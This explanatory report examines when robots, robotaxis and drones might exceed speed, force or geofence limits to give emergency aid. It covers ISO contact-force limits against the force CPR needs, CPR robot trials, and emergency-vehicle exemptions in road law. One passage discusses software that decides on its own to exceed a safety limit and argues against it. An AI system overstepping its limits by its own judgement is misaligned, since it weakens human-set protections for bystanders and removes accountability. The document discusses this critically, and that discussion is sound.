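# When robots and self-driving vehicles should exceed their operating limits to give emergency aid

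## What limits do robots and self-driving vehicles work under, and what are the limits for?

Operating limits restrict how fast robots, self-driving vehicles and drones may move, how much force they may apply and where they may go. Lawmakers set some limits, engineers build others into the machines, and the companies that run the machines add their own. Almost all of them exist to keep people from harm. But in a medical emergency, the same limits can keep a machine from helping someone, so it matters whether the machine has a way to exceed them.

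If a passenger collapses while riding alone in a driverless taxi, nobody in the car can shake them, check for breathing or decide to go to a hospital. A similar problem already arises often when riders fall asleep and don't respond. Carlson and Lung (2026), in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, describe a rider of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, who dozed off on a six-minute trip in Los Angeles and woke to firefighters opening the door nearly an hour after the trip had ended. A remote assistant, who can see into the car and talk through its speakers, had repeatedly tried to wake the rider and then called 911. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If the remote assistant can't tell whether the rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers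 are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. About 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital.

When a person has no pulse, the standard first aid is to push hard and fast on the breastbone until help comes. A home robot standing beside that person has arms, but there is a cap on how hard they may press on a human body.

A drone carrying a defibrillator, the device that shocks a heart back into rhythm, to a person in cardiac arrest might reach the edge of the area where its operator has permission to fly while the patient is still a few hundred metres away.

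### Speed, force and place

Limits on force matter most for machines that touch people. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft international safety standard for robots in homes and public places, defines a hazardous force as one that creates an unacceptable risk at some point of the robot, and defines a hazardous speed in the same way. Neither definition contains a number, because the risk depends on the robot and its use. One common way to meet such a requirement is power and force limiting, in which engineers cap the force and pressure the robot can apply so that it doesn't seriously harm a person it bumps into.

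A geofence, a boundary stored in software, usually limits where a machine may go. It depends on an accurate estimate of the machine's position, and positioning systems drift. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which sets rules for cars that park themselves, allows for such errors. If a temporary positioning error makes a car appear to have left its permitted area, the car may continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside.

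For self-driving vehicles, geography is one part of a wider limit called the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which engineers have designed the system to work and shown that it does. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), under which EU authorities approve driverless vehicles, lists rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings and type of road alongside location. An ODD is specific to the vehicle, and *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) notes that it changes with every change of sensors or design. The same downpour can therefore be within one taxi's ODD and outside another's.

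When a vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, EU law requires it to carry out a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the vehicle has stopped. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples of how this can vary. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt on the spot.

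The name is a little misleading here. The EU text defines the condition by the risk of a crash, which stopping does lower. But stopping does nothing for a passenger in cardiac arrest, and it may well leave that passenger further from a hospital. BSI's wording also referred to a crash until 2022, when it changed to "a collision or other loss". That could in principle include a passenger's death from illness, but the reasons BSI lists for ending a trip are breakdowns, system failures, leaving the ODD and drivers who don't respond. Both definitions were written with a faulty vehicle in mind, while the vehicle in the taxi case is working properly.

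Robots have a counterpart, the protective stop, in which the control system halts the robot automatically, for example when a person comes too close. An emergency stop is one that a person triggers, typically with a red button. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the standard for industrial robots, treats the two in separate clauses. A protective stop is an example of a safety function, a part of the control system that engineers build to a required reliability and that keeps a hazard within bounds whatever commands the rest of the software sends. If the planning software, which selects the robot's next action, commands an arm to move at twice the permitted speed, the safety function measures the arm's actual speed, compares it with the stored limit and stops the arm, regardless of the reason for the command.

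### Where a limit sits

A road speed limit, a speed monitor inside a robot arm and a taxi company's decision to keep its cars off motorways all restrict what a machine does, but going beyond each one is a different kind of act.

A legal limit, such as one on a road sign, does not physically prevent a car from exceeding it. But exceeding it is a breach, and somebody may have to answer for it in court unless an exemption or a defence applies.

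Planning software can't exceed a certified safety function. Someone would have to disable the function or have built a second, higher setting into it beforehand, and either way the original assessment would no longer cover the machine. So if the home robot's force cap is a certified safety function, the robot can't decide during an emergency to press harder than the cap allows. Its engineers settled whether it could when they built the cap.

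Company policy is the easiest of the three limits to change, because the companies set it themselves. Carlson and Lung report that robotaxi companies often require their remote assistants to call 911 when a rider doesn't respond. Jalopnik's *Waymo Riders Are Falling Asleep, Finding Trash, Giving Birth* adds that Waymo keeps a team of agents to coordinate with first responders and that Zoox, another robotaxi company, gives riders an emergency call button. A company that keeps its taxis out of a district for commercial reasons can let one in to reach a hospital, if the car's approval covers the district.

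These layers of limits stack and sometimes merge. The EU's parking rules set a ceiling of 30 km/h and require each manufacturer to specify a lower maximum suited to the parking areas where the car will operate. If a manufacturer specifies 10 km/h, a car travelling at 15 km/h is under the legal ceiling but over its manufacturer's limit. The operational design domain (ODD) works in a similar way. Under the 2022 regulation, the manufacturer sets the boundary and the law requires the vehicle to stop there. The manufacturer's engineering choice therefore becomes legally binding, and the company is not free to waive it even once.

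The 2022 regulation also allows a remote assistant (called a "remote intervention operator" in the text) to change a vehicle's route or stopping point, but not to drive it. If the vehicle's safety concept includes a remote assistant, the vehicle must have cameras covering the cabin and a way for passengers to call. A remote assistant in Europe could therefore send a taxi with a collapsed passenger to the nearest hospital without exceeding any limit, as long as the hospital is within the ODD. Much useful aid can similarly be given within the limits. The hard cases are those where the hospital is outside the ODD or driving there at the ordinary speed takes too long.

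### Known risk and unmeasured risk

Some limits cap a risk that people understand fairly well. Engineers can measure how contact force relates to pain and injury, so they can at least estimate how much the risk rises when a robot exceeds its force limit.

Other limits, most clearly the edge of an operational design domain (ODD), mark where testing stopped. Regulators increasingly approve self-driving systems on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The UN regulation for driverless vehicles, dated 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), takes this approach. Its drafters described it as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated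 Driving Systems* (2026). The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026), but the argument that it does so covers only the conditions the manufacturer considered. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* explains that engineers can use the ODD to limit the scope of the safety case, but that this is valid only if the vehicle has ways of staying inside the ODD.

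Outside its operating domain, a car may be perfectly safe or may fail to see a cyclist, and nobody has the evidence to tell which. This is a different problem from facing a high risk. Someone who knows how much added risk a trip poses to others can roughly weigh it against a patient's life. If the added risk hasn't been measured, they can't make that comparison and may be tempted to treat the risk as zero.

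The two kinds of limit often look the same. A drone's boundary on a map might mark a well-understood hazard, such as an airport beyond it, or only the edge of the area where the operator applied for permission to fly. A speed limit can be of both kinds at once. Researchers have studied for decades how danger grows with speed when humans drive. But if a manufacturer has never tested its automated car above the legal limit, a car that goes 20 km/h over it faces both the familiar danger of speed and the unknown risk of how its sensors and software will behave.

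### Four acts that "emergency" can cover

Discussions of automated machines in emergencies tend to treat several possible actions as one, even though the reasons for and against exceeding a limit differ between them.

Evading a crash is the best-developed of these, but it is useful here only as a contrast. EU law already requires a driverless vehicle to detect the risk of a collision and to brake or steer away. The danger comes from the traffic, the manoeuvre takes seconds, and the manufacturer designs and tests the vehicle to perform it. A passenger's heart attack is unrelated to the traffic and lasts many minutes.

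A vehicle makes way for an ambulance so that someone else can give aid, and it may need to cross a solid line or put two wheels on the kerb to do so. Most of the recorded problems have involved vehicles that did too little. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences. Texas has since tightened its rules and now requires emergency response plans, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports. In these cases the hazard was a stationary vehicle, which is what a minimal risk condition is meant to achieve.

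Carrying a patient creates pressure to exceed limits on speed and on where a vehicle may go. In December 2025 a passenger in labour gave birth in a Waymo car on the way to a San Francisco hospital. Support staff noticed unusual activity and called the rider and then 911, while the car kept going, according to 6abc's *Passenger gives birth in Waymo on way to San Francisco hospital* (2025). The hospital was already the destination, so the car could help just by finishing its trip. If it had sped or run red lights to arrive sooner, people in the crosswalks would have borne much of the extra risk. The defibrillator drone is a similar case, although it carries equipment rather than a patient, because the added danger falls on people under the flight path and on other aircraft.

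Applying force to a patient, as in chest compressions, is different because the person at risk is mostly the person the machine is trying to save. The risk of a cracked rib is worth taking for someone without a pulse, but a robot that wrongly gives compressions to someone who has only fainted could do them serious harm. The 2024 draft for service robots provides no requirements for transporting people and excludes robots that are medical devices. A home robot that gave chest compressions or carried people would therefore fall outside its scope, whatever the robot's force setting.

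### Planned exceptions and the machine's own judgement

An emergency override is a defined, temporary change that lets a machine exceed an operating limit to give aid. It is a planned exception if people write and approve it before the machine goes into service. It is not a planned exception if the software reaches a limit, has no instruction for the case, and calculates on its own that exceeding the limit would be better. A bystander might not be able to tell which of the two had happened.

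Planned exceptions to operating limits already exist, though not for sick passengers. Where no specific traffic rule applies, the 2022 EU regulation caps horizontal acceleration at 2.4 m/s² for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, but it adds that exceeding the cap "might be appropriate" in cases such as emergency operations. It does not specify how far the vehicle may exceed the cap or exactly which cases count. The regulation is more specific about the stop at the end of a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle should aim to slow at no more than 4.0 m/s², but it may brake harder if the driving system or the vehicle has a severe failure, which is a trigger an engineer can build a test for.

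Planning departures from the limits is better partly because a manufacturer can gather evidence about them beforehand. If it intends to let its taxis exceed some speed with a patient aboard, it can first test them at that speed and measure some of the risk. It can also count false activations, in which the override would start when nothing warranted it. It can't do either for departures that the software generates later, because nobody can list them in advance.

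Planning an exception also settles who is accountable for the result, because a court or regulator can question the person or body that approved it. A remote assistant who approves a departure from the limits on the spot is also a human decision-maker, but the exception counts as planned only if someone gave the assistant that authority beforehand and specified what it covers.

Perhaps the strongest reason to keep the two apart is that letting software depart from a limit on its own judgement weakens the limit on ordinary days. If software may set a limit aside whenever its reasoning seems good enough, the limit protects people only as well as that reasoning does, including when a sensor is dirty or a passenger pretends to be ill to get home faster. A fleet also runs many copies of the same software, so one bad inference can recur in every car that meets the same circumstances, whereas a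 human driver who wrongly decides to run a red light makes one mistake at one junction.

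## Would first aid need more force than safety standards let a robot use?

Chest compressions would need more force than the safety limit for industrial robots allows. Pushing an adult's breastbone down by 5 cm takes about 500 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 50 kg person. That is about 3.6 times the 140 N limit for an industrial robot that traps a worker's chest against something. But safety researchers worked out that limit for accidents at work, and a chest compression is a deliberate medical act, so it isn't obvious that the limit would apply.

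### Where the contact limits come from

A robot with power and force limiting can work next to people without a fence, provided that any bump is tolerable. In 2016, ISO set numerical limits for tolerable contact in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, commissioned much of the research behind the specification, and DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives the same limits. Each part of the body has one limit for pressure and another for force, and a robot must stay within both.

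The pressure limits are pain thresholds. Researchers in Mainz pressed a metal plunger, 14 mm square, against 100 volunteers and recorded the pressure at which each began to feel pain. The limit is the third quartile of those readings, so about three in four volunteers had begun to feel pain by that pressure. For the breastbone, the limit is 120 N per square centimetre.

The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how DGUV's research institute searched the literature on injuries from outside forces and derived values from 180 sources, including the 140 N for the chest. The values are meant to keep any injury below the lowest grade of a standard injury scale. The chest value did not come from pressing on volunteers until they felt pain, although people often call the whole table "pain thresholds". DGUV considers the values conservative enough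 and said that more research was on the way.

A force limit is needed as well as a pressure limit to protect the tissue beneath the skin. A thickly padded robot can spread its push so widely that the pressure on the skin is negligible, yet still squeeze that deeper tissue.

The table also sets separate limits for clamping and brief contact. In clamping, which engineers call quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part against a wall or other fixed surface, and the force builds up and stays. In brief (transient) contact, the robot strikes someone who is free to move, so the force peaks and then drops. The body tolerates a short blow better than a sustained squeeze, so for most regions the brief limits are double the clamping limits, which makes the brief limit for the chest 280 N. The table doesn't allow higher force for brief contact with the skull, forehead or face.

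For *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a team in Magdeburg later tested 112 people of working age to try to replace the borrowed force values with measured ones. To imitate clamping, an operator turned a crank that pressed a contact piece into the body at 1 mm per second, and the volunteer released it with a switch at the first slight pain. To imitate a blow, the team swung a pendulum at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". With blunt surfaces, people tolerated between 1.1 and 2.7 times as much force in a blow as in clamping, depending on the body part, so a limit for blows set at double the clamping limit is too high for some body parts and too low for others. The tests injured nobody. According to earlier experiments that the team cites, bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force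 at which pain begins.

In 2025 ISO folded most of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. Most of that material went into Part 2, which covers finished applications, rather than Part 1, which covers the robot alone. ISO put it there because working alongside people is a property of the application, since the same arm can be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade. Neither part therefore uses the term "collaborative robot" for a type of machine. Clearance for an arm to touch people in one job doesn't extend to another, so a company that added chest compressions to a robot's duties would be creating a new application that needed its own assessment from the start.

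The contact limits also have limited legal weight. In Part 2, ISO (2025) puts the limits for clamping and brief contact in an annex marked "informative", meaning guidance, while the annex on how far a robot must keep from people is a requirement. ISO (2025) calls the European edition as a whole "one voluntary means" of meeting EU machinery law. A manufacturer can take another route if it can show that its machine meets the law's essential requirements.

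### A chest compression in newtons

Resuscitation guidelines call for chest compressions 5 to 6 cm deep, at 100 to 120 a minute, according to the review *Key physiological indicators and technological trends in physiology-directed cardiopulmonary resuscitation*. *Finite Element Analysis of a Rib Cage Model* (Jeon, Sul and colleagues, 2024) estimated the force this takes, using a computer model of the ribs and breastbone built from a scan of a healthy man in his forties. In the model, 5 cm took about 500 N and 6 cm about 550 N. Similarly, *A remote-controlled automatic chest compression device capable of moving compression position* (Suh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reported measurements of 500 N or more at 5 cm on a mannequin.

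The clamping limit is the right comparison because the patient is lying on a hard floor and the chest can't move away from the robot. A force of 500 N is also about 1.8 times the higher limit for a brief blow.

The obstacle to chest compressions is the force limit, not the pressure limit. Spread evenly, 500 N stays within the breastbone's pressure limit on any pad larger than about 4.2 square centimetres, and the heel of a hand is several times that size. The force limit is meant to keep heavy loads off deep tissue, but a compression has to load deep tissue to move blood. Engineers can make an ordinary robot comply by adding padding or rounding its edges, but such measures wouldn't help here.

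The ratio of 3.6 holds for one modelled chest, and real chests vary widely. Among adults who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, the force needed to push the breastbone down 38 mm ranged from 98 to 530 N, according to figures in *A randomized cross-over study of the quality of cardiopulmonary resuscitation among females*. A robot could compress the softest of these chests that far within the 140 N limit, but the stiffest would need nearly four times the limit, and 38 mm is still more than a centimetre short of the recommended depth. The force needed also fell as compressions continued.

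Raising the force cap alone would be a poor way to let a robot give chest compressions. In Jeon and colleagues' model, only 50 N separates the recommended depth from the depth at which complications become a concern, a small margin compared with the variation between patients. A robot that always pushed with 500 N would go too deep in a soft chest and not deep enough in a stiff one. A robot would need to measure how far the breastbone moves and adjust its force to reach the recommended depth, with the force cap as a backup limit.

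Compressions done properly also cause injuries. Jeon and colleagues cite rib fracture rates between 35% and 96%, with the higher rates in older people. A fracture is far more serious than the onset of pain, and more serious than bruising. But they also say that prompt resuscitation can double or triple the patient's chance of survival.

### Would the robot be breaking the limit?

ISO/TS 15066 covers unintended contact between a person and a robot, typically when a worker reaches for a falling part just as the arm swings round. According to the Magdeburg team's summary, the specification treats any such contact as a hazard and says it must not go beyond the onset of pain. A robot that pushes on the chest of a person in cardiac arrest makes contact on purpose and for that person's benefit. The patient is also unconscious, so pain is a poor measure of harm.

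ISO 10218 excludes medical use and the healthcare of a person, and DGUV's guidance leaves out household, service and medical robots. Strictly, then, the 140 N limit doesn't apply to a home robot, even in an ordinary collision with a person. A manufacturer might well use the figure anyway, because the 2024 draft for service robots defines a hazardous force without giving a number. But that would mean applying a value meant for working adults in homes with children and frail people.

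A chest compression therefore probably doesn't breach the contact limits, but because it falls outside the standard, meeting the standard doesn't show that a robot can give compressions safely. Giving them is a medical function, so a manufacturer that wanted to offer it would have to satisfy the rules for medical devices, with evidence that the robot helps patients.

The robot's own force cap would also still apply, and if it is a certified safety function, the builders would have to provide a second, higher setting. According to DGUV's guidance for industrial robots, most have adjustable limits, but a person changing them has to use an enabling switch, which permits motion only while someone holds it. It must also be impossible to change the limits in a way that creates a hazard. A first-aid setting would need equivalent safeguards in a room where the only person present may be unconscious.

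The word "intended" is also a problem. If a robot misidentifies a faint as a cardiac arrest and starts chest compressions, the contact is intended, but it causes the kind of injury the limits are meant to prevent. An exemption for intended contact therefore can't depend on the robot's assessment at that moment. The 2024 draft for service robots has a more useful term, "allowed contact", which ISO defines as any contact that the manufacturer permits. Under this definition, the manufacturer decides before the robot is sold. If it permits chest compressions under stated conditions and gets them approved, they are a planned exception.

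If a robot is right that a person has no pulse, and its compressions actually circulate blood, that person has very little to lose and is no safer with a robot that stands idle while its maker waits for approval. How a robot could be sure that someone has collapsed is a separate problem. Researchers have tested whether machines can give good compressions.

### Machines that already press this hard

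Hospitals and ambulance crews have used mechanical compression devices for years. *Physiology-Guided Resuscitation* describes two designs, one that tightens a band around the chest and one that drives a piston onto the breastbone. Machines therefore already use this much force on people, but they do so as medical devices, after a human has decided that the patient needs it. The devices have not improved survival. *Physiology-Guided Resuscitation* finds outcomes no better than with compressions by hand, and possibly more complications, such as collapsed lungs. The devices are useful where people struggle to keep going, such as during a long resuscitation, in a moving ambulance or at a scene with too few rescuers. A robot alone with a patient would be an extreme case of too few rescuers, so it may be fairer to compare its compressions with no compressions at all.

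Researchers in Seoul have built CPR robots that can change where they press on the chest. Their first system, described in *End-tidal CO2-guided automated robot CPR system in the pig* (2018), measured the carbon dioxide at the end of each exhalation. This level rises as more blood reaches the lungs, so the robot tried different positions and used the reading to find the best one. The team stopped the hearts of 18 pigs for 11 minutes, then randomly assigned six to the robot, six to a commercial piston device called LUCAS and six to compressions by hand.

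The robot revived five pigs, LUCAS four and the human rescuers three. With groups this small, those differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). Two days later, the pigs in the robot group had significantly less neurological damage than those in the manual group. They also did better than the LUCAS group, but that difference was not quite significant. If the benefit is real, it may come from where the robot pressed, since LUCAS also presses hard and regularly, but always in the same place.

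The second Seoul machine had a motorised piston on a frame, and an operator could control it through a cable from about 10 metres away, partly to keep staff away from patients with COVID-19. Suh and colleagues compared it with the LUCAS 3 in 16 pigs, after seven minutes without blood flow. The rate of revival and the pressure that drives blood through the heart muscle were similar in both groups. But blood flow to the head was lower with the new machine, although the two machines had performed almost identically on a mannequin. The team attributes this to the legs of the frame bending under load, which kept some of the force from reaching the chest.

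That failure matters for any robot that isn't strapped to the patient. When a machine pushes down with 500 N, the chest pushes back with 500 N. The Seoul device's frame joins the piston to a plate under the patient's back, so the two forces balance within the device. A robot kneeling beside the patient has only its own weight to hold it down. If it weighs less than about 50 kg, it can't hold a steady 500 N and could reach that force only in short thrusts, even with a higher software limit.

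Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advances in the Application of AI Robots in Critical Care*, also cite a study in which robotic compressions revived more patients than manual ones did. *Key physiological indicators and technological trends in physiology-directed cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports more modest evidence. It covers machines that adjust their own compressions to the body's response. These have been tested in animals and, according to the paper, are still far from clinical use. One of them, from 2020, adjusted its compressions to the pressure driving blood through the heart and improved circulation over half an hour of resuscitation. In the Seoul pig experiments, the researchers had stopped the heart themselves, so the machine did not have to detect whether there was a pulse.

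General-purpose robots are further behind. In *Humanoids in Hospitals* (2025), Atar and colleagues tested a remotely operated Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, on seven medical procedures that included physical examinations, emergency interventions and work with needles. It did best at ventilating a patient and at tasks guided by ultrasound. One of its main weaknesses was a lack of force in procedures that require strength. The motors in a robot like this may limit its force more than any safety standard does.

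### Which standard covers which robot

Of the four ISO documents that cover robot safety here, only ISO 10218 is both new and finished. The revision of ISO 13482, for service robots, has reached its final draft. Humanoids raise an extra problem because they have to balance, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes a separate project for such machines, ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* gives the intended scope of the fourth document, ISO 25874, which is meant to collect the requirements that industrial and service robots share.

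| Standard | Robots covered | Exclusions that bear on first aid | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots in workplaces closed to the public | Medical use, healthcare, household and service robots, lifting people | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 (revision) | Service robots, personal and professional | In the 2024 draft: medical devices, military and public-force robots, flying robots, speeds above 20 km/h | Final draft, in the approval phase in June 2026 |
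| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | Any use outside industry, including homes and medical care | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Medical devices, lifting or transporting people | Working draft |

ISO registered the final draft of its revision of ISO 13482 for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval almost a year later. The revision will replace the 2014 edition once it passes.

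A humanoid in a home would be under ISO 13482 while it fetched the shopping and under medical-device rules while it gave chest compressions. ISO 25785-1 wouldn't apply, because it is for industry only and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings. ISO 13482 would cover the humanoid as a household helper. Its 2024 draft applies to robots with several intended uses if at least one is within its scope, so adding a first-aid function wouldn't remove the whole robot from the standard.

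The exclusions also affect other kinds of help. The draft would not cover a delivery robot carrying a defibrillator along a pavement if the robot was built to go faster than 20 km/h. The phrase "public force" appears to exclude police robots, which could be among the first machines to reach a casualty.

The standards cover lifting and dragging even less. ISO 10218 and the plan for ISO 25874 both exclude lifting or transporting people. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 had clauses on robots that carry people, but ISO deleted them from the 2024 draft. A manufacturer whose robot was meant to drag an unconscious person out of a smoky room would find no limit that applies in any of the four documents, and no agreed method for showing that the robot could do it without injuring the person's neck.

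### What the standards do provide for emergencies

The best-established emergency provision is for people trapped by the robot itself. Pressing the emergency stop halts the arm but may not free the person, because many robots have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off. DGUV therefore requires that people always have a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes so that they can push the arm away. It also asks for simple instructions on stopping, restarting and retracting the robot in an emergency.

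Both parts of ISO 10218 have a clause on "movement without drive power" and require the instructions to cover it. The robot can't move itself with the drive power off, so the clause lets people nearby move it, such as the trapped worker, a colleague or a rescuer. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has a clause on "moving robot in emergency situations" among its requirements for the control system. Judging by its title, this clause seems to be about people who need to move a robot, such as one that has stopped across a doorway during a fire.

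These provisions are planned exceptions of a sort, since engineers build them in before anything goes wrong. But they cover emergencies in which the robot is the danger or the obstacle, and they let a person overcome it. Chest compressions would need a provision that lets the robot use more force on someone who can neither consent nor push it away.

Even the existing remedy, cutting the power, is harder to apply to humanoids. ISO defines a balancing robot as one that needs active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. If such a robot is leaning over a patient when someone cuts the power, it may fall on the patient. Its builders would need to let it move clear first, which means leaving it enough power to move after a person has told it to stop.

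## When may a human driver break road rules in an emergency?

Robot standards make little provision for helping someone in an emergency, but road law covers it in detail. Lawmakers have exempted drivers of ambulances, fire engines and police cars from certain rules in advance. Any other driver who decides on the spot to break a rule has to persuade a court afterwards that the danger justified it. Courts accept this defence, known as necessity, much less readily than the exemption for emergency vehicles.

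### What the exemptions allow

California's *Vehicle Code section 21055* (Public.Law) exempts drivers of emergency vehicles from most rules of the road, but *CA Veh Code Section 21056* (Public.Law) still requires them to drive with due care. New York's *Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1104* (Public.Law) gives them fewer privileges. In the UK, section 87 of the *Road Traffic Regulation Act* (1984) exempts them only from speed limits. Section 35 of the German road traffic regulations (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz) exempts them from all of those regulations.

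| | California | New York | UK (England and Wales) | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Drivers of authorised emergency vehicles | Drivers of authorised emergency vehicles | Vehicles in use for fire, ambulance or police purposes, and some other responders | Armed forces, police, fire service, disaster relief, customs; ambulance-service vehicles |
| Purpose | Emergency call, rescue, pursuit or fire alarm | Emergency operation | Any such use that the speed limit would be likely to hinder | Urgent public duties; for ambulances, saving life or preventing serious harm to health |
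| Rules lifted | Most rules of the road | Parking, red lights and stop signs, speed, direction of travel | Speed limits | All of the road traffic regulations |
| Warning | Red lamp, and siren as reasonably necessary | The same, except for police | None | None |
| Training | None | None | Only for National Crime Agency drivers | None |
| Remaining duty | Due regard for safety; no arbitrary use | Due regard for safety; liability for recklessness | General law on careless and dangerous driving | Due regard for public safety and order; criminal law |

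The UK exemption depends on what a vehicle is being used for, which leaves room for dispute. The rules on who may fit a siren and blue lights use a similar phrase, "ambulance purposes". Mr Justice Jay (2014), in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Issler & Anor*, considered how it applied to two volunteers from Hatzola, a first-aid group that mainly serves the Jewish community in Salford and Bury. Hatzola's volunteers reached patients in under two minutes on average, against seven to ten for NHS ambulances, but they rarely took anyone to hospital. An earlier ruling had tied "ambulance purposes" to carrying the sick or injured. The volunteers' lawyer pointed out that under that ruling they might qualify if they drove a casualty away, but not if they stayed and gave treatment that could save the person's life. Jay thought Parliament should decide whether to widen the exemptions. In 2015 Parliament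 extended section 87 to vehicles that aren't ambulances but are responding to an emergency at the request of an NHS ambulance service. Volunteers can't claim an exemption under that clause based on their own view of how urgent a case is.

The purpose also determines when an exemption ends. California's exemption covers the drive to a fire alarm but generally not the drive back. German law goes further and exempts drivers from a particular rule only if the emergency requires breaking it. *Führen von Feuerwehrfahrzeugen im Einsatz* (Fischer, 2026), a course for fire-service drivers by a judge who is also a fire officer, gives the example of a crew driving out to relieve colleagues. The crew has no reason to speed because its arrival isn't urgent. But if it can reach the site only by a road closed to traffic, it may use that road.

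In California, an emergency driver who doesn't show the red lamp has no exemption from road rules. In Germany, according to Fischer, a driver's special rights don't depend on signals, though drivers often believe they do. An unmarked police car filming traffic, for example, may use its special rights without any signal. When the blue light and siren are used together, everyone else must clear the way. Without them, a German fire engine may still cross on red, but other drivers have no duty to let it through.

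None of the four laws makes training a general condition. The UK Parliament passed such a condition in *Road Safety Act 2006, Section 19* (2006), but it was still not in force in August 2026. It would limit the speed exemption to people who had completed a course in high-speed driving or were taking one. Employers set some limits of their own. Section 87 sets no maximum, but Gwent Police (2022), a force in Wales, allows its standard drivers to exceed a limit by at most 20 mph, and never to go above 90 mph on motorways and dual carriageways. Fischer thinks a fixed margin would be arbitrary as a legal test in Germany, because whether a speed is excessive depends on the road, the traffic and the call.

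### Due regard and a crash at a red light

"Due regard" means that a driver who may break a rule must still take care not to hurt anyone. Breaking a traffic rule can normally count by itself as evidence of negligence. In California, according to a judgment quoted by Alexi, a legal research company, a court can't find an exempt driver negligent merely for breaking a rule the exemption covers, but it can if the driver failed to show due regard in the circumstances. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 730. Emergency Vehicle Exemption* (2024) instructs juries that the side relying on the exemption must prove that it applied.

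New York protects its emergency drivers more strongly. In *Granath v Monroe County*, Chief Judge Wilson (2026) describes a crash near Rochester in November 2019. Deputy Sheriff Khadija Fong was driving to a road accident with unknown injuries and came to a red light where cars were waiting. Fong pulled round them, stopped at least once, switched on the emergency lights and waited for traffic from the left to give way, then drove out and hit Gary and Lorraine Granath's vehicle, which was coming from the right on a green light.

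The lower courts had dismissed the Granaths' claim without a trial, so New York's highest court had to accept their version wherever the evidence conflicted. It assumed that Fong had used neither siren nor horn, and either hadn't looked to the right or couldn't see. It still ruled for the county, six to one. Under section 1104 an emergency driver is liable only for "reckless disregard", which means consciously ignoring a known or obvious risk so great that harm is highly probable. A momentary lapse of judgement isn't enough, and Fong had taken several precautions. The Granaths also argued that the sheriff's department required its deputies to use a siren. The court answered that an employer's internal rules can't create liability when they are stricter than the law.

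Judge Rivera, dissenting, thought a jury should have decided whether it was reckless to enter a junction without adequate warning and with a blocked view. That argument has some merit, because the statute requires due regard as well as forbidding recklessness, and under the ruling the duty of due regard has little effect on who pays. The ruling also left the Granaths, who had a green light, to bear the losses from somebody else's emergency.

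New York's protection has limits. In *Campbell v City of Elmira* (1994), Judge Bellacosa upheld a jury's verdict against a city whose fire engine had crossed on red into the path of a motorcyclist, even though the engine was going only 10 to 15 mph. On the jury's reading of the evidence, the driver had made almost no effort to check the light or the traffic. In *Kabir v County of Monroe* (2011), Judge Read also confined the recklessness test to the privileges that section 1104 lists. If an officer on an emergency call rear-ends a car while glancing at a screen, none of those privileges is involved, and ordinary negligence is enough for liability.

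German drivers who fail to show due regard keep their exemption but commit a separate regulatory offence, as Fischer explains. The exemption covers only the traffic regulations, so it doesn't excuse crimes such as endangering traffic or negligently injuring someone. Fischer therefore tells drivers to make sure others have noticed them and have had time to react, which can mean entering a junction at walking pace. In Britain, *Comply with road safety regulations*, guidance from the national body of fire chiefs (NFCC), also reminds crews that the laws on dangerous and careless driving still apply to them. Other drivers have responsibilities too. In a 1997 case, an English court put 60% of the blame for a collision on a driver who had crossed on green without hearing or seeing an ambulance, according to a note in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Harris*.

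### Private drivers and the necessity defence

These exemptions don't cover a parent who speeds to hospital with a child who can't breathe. If the police bring a charge, the parent's remaining option is a defence based on necessity, which has different requirements in American, German and English law.

In the United States, the defence for breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm is usually called choice of evils. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, sets three main conditions. First, the driver must believe that breaking the rule is necessary to avoid a harm, and that harm must be greater than the one the rule exists to prevent. Second, no other law may provide an exception or defence for the specific situation. Third, the legislature must not have plainly intended to exclude the defence. A driver who carelessly misjudged the need can still be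 guilty of an offence that requires only carelessness. States have their own versions, and New York's also requires that the emergency be imminent and not the driver's fault.

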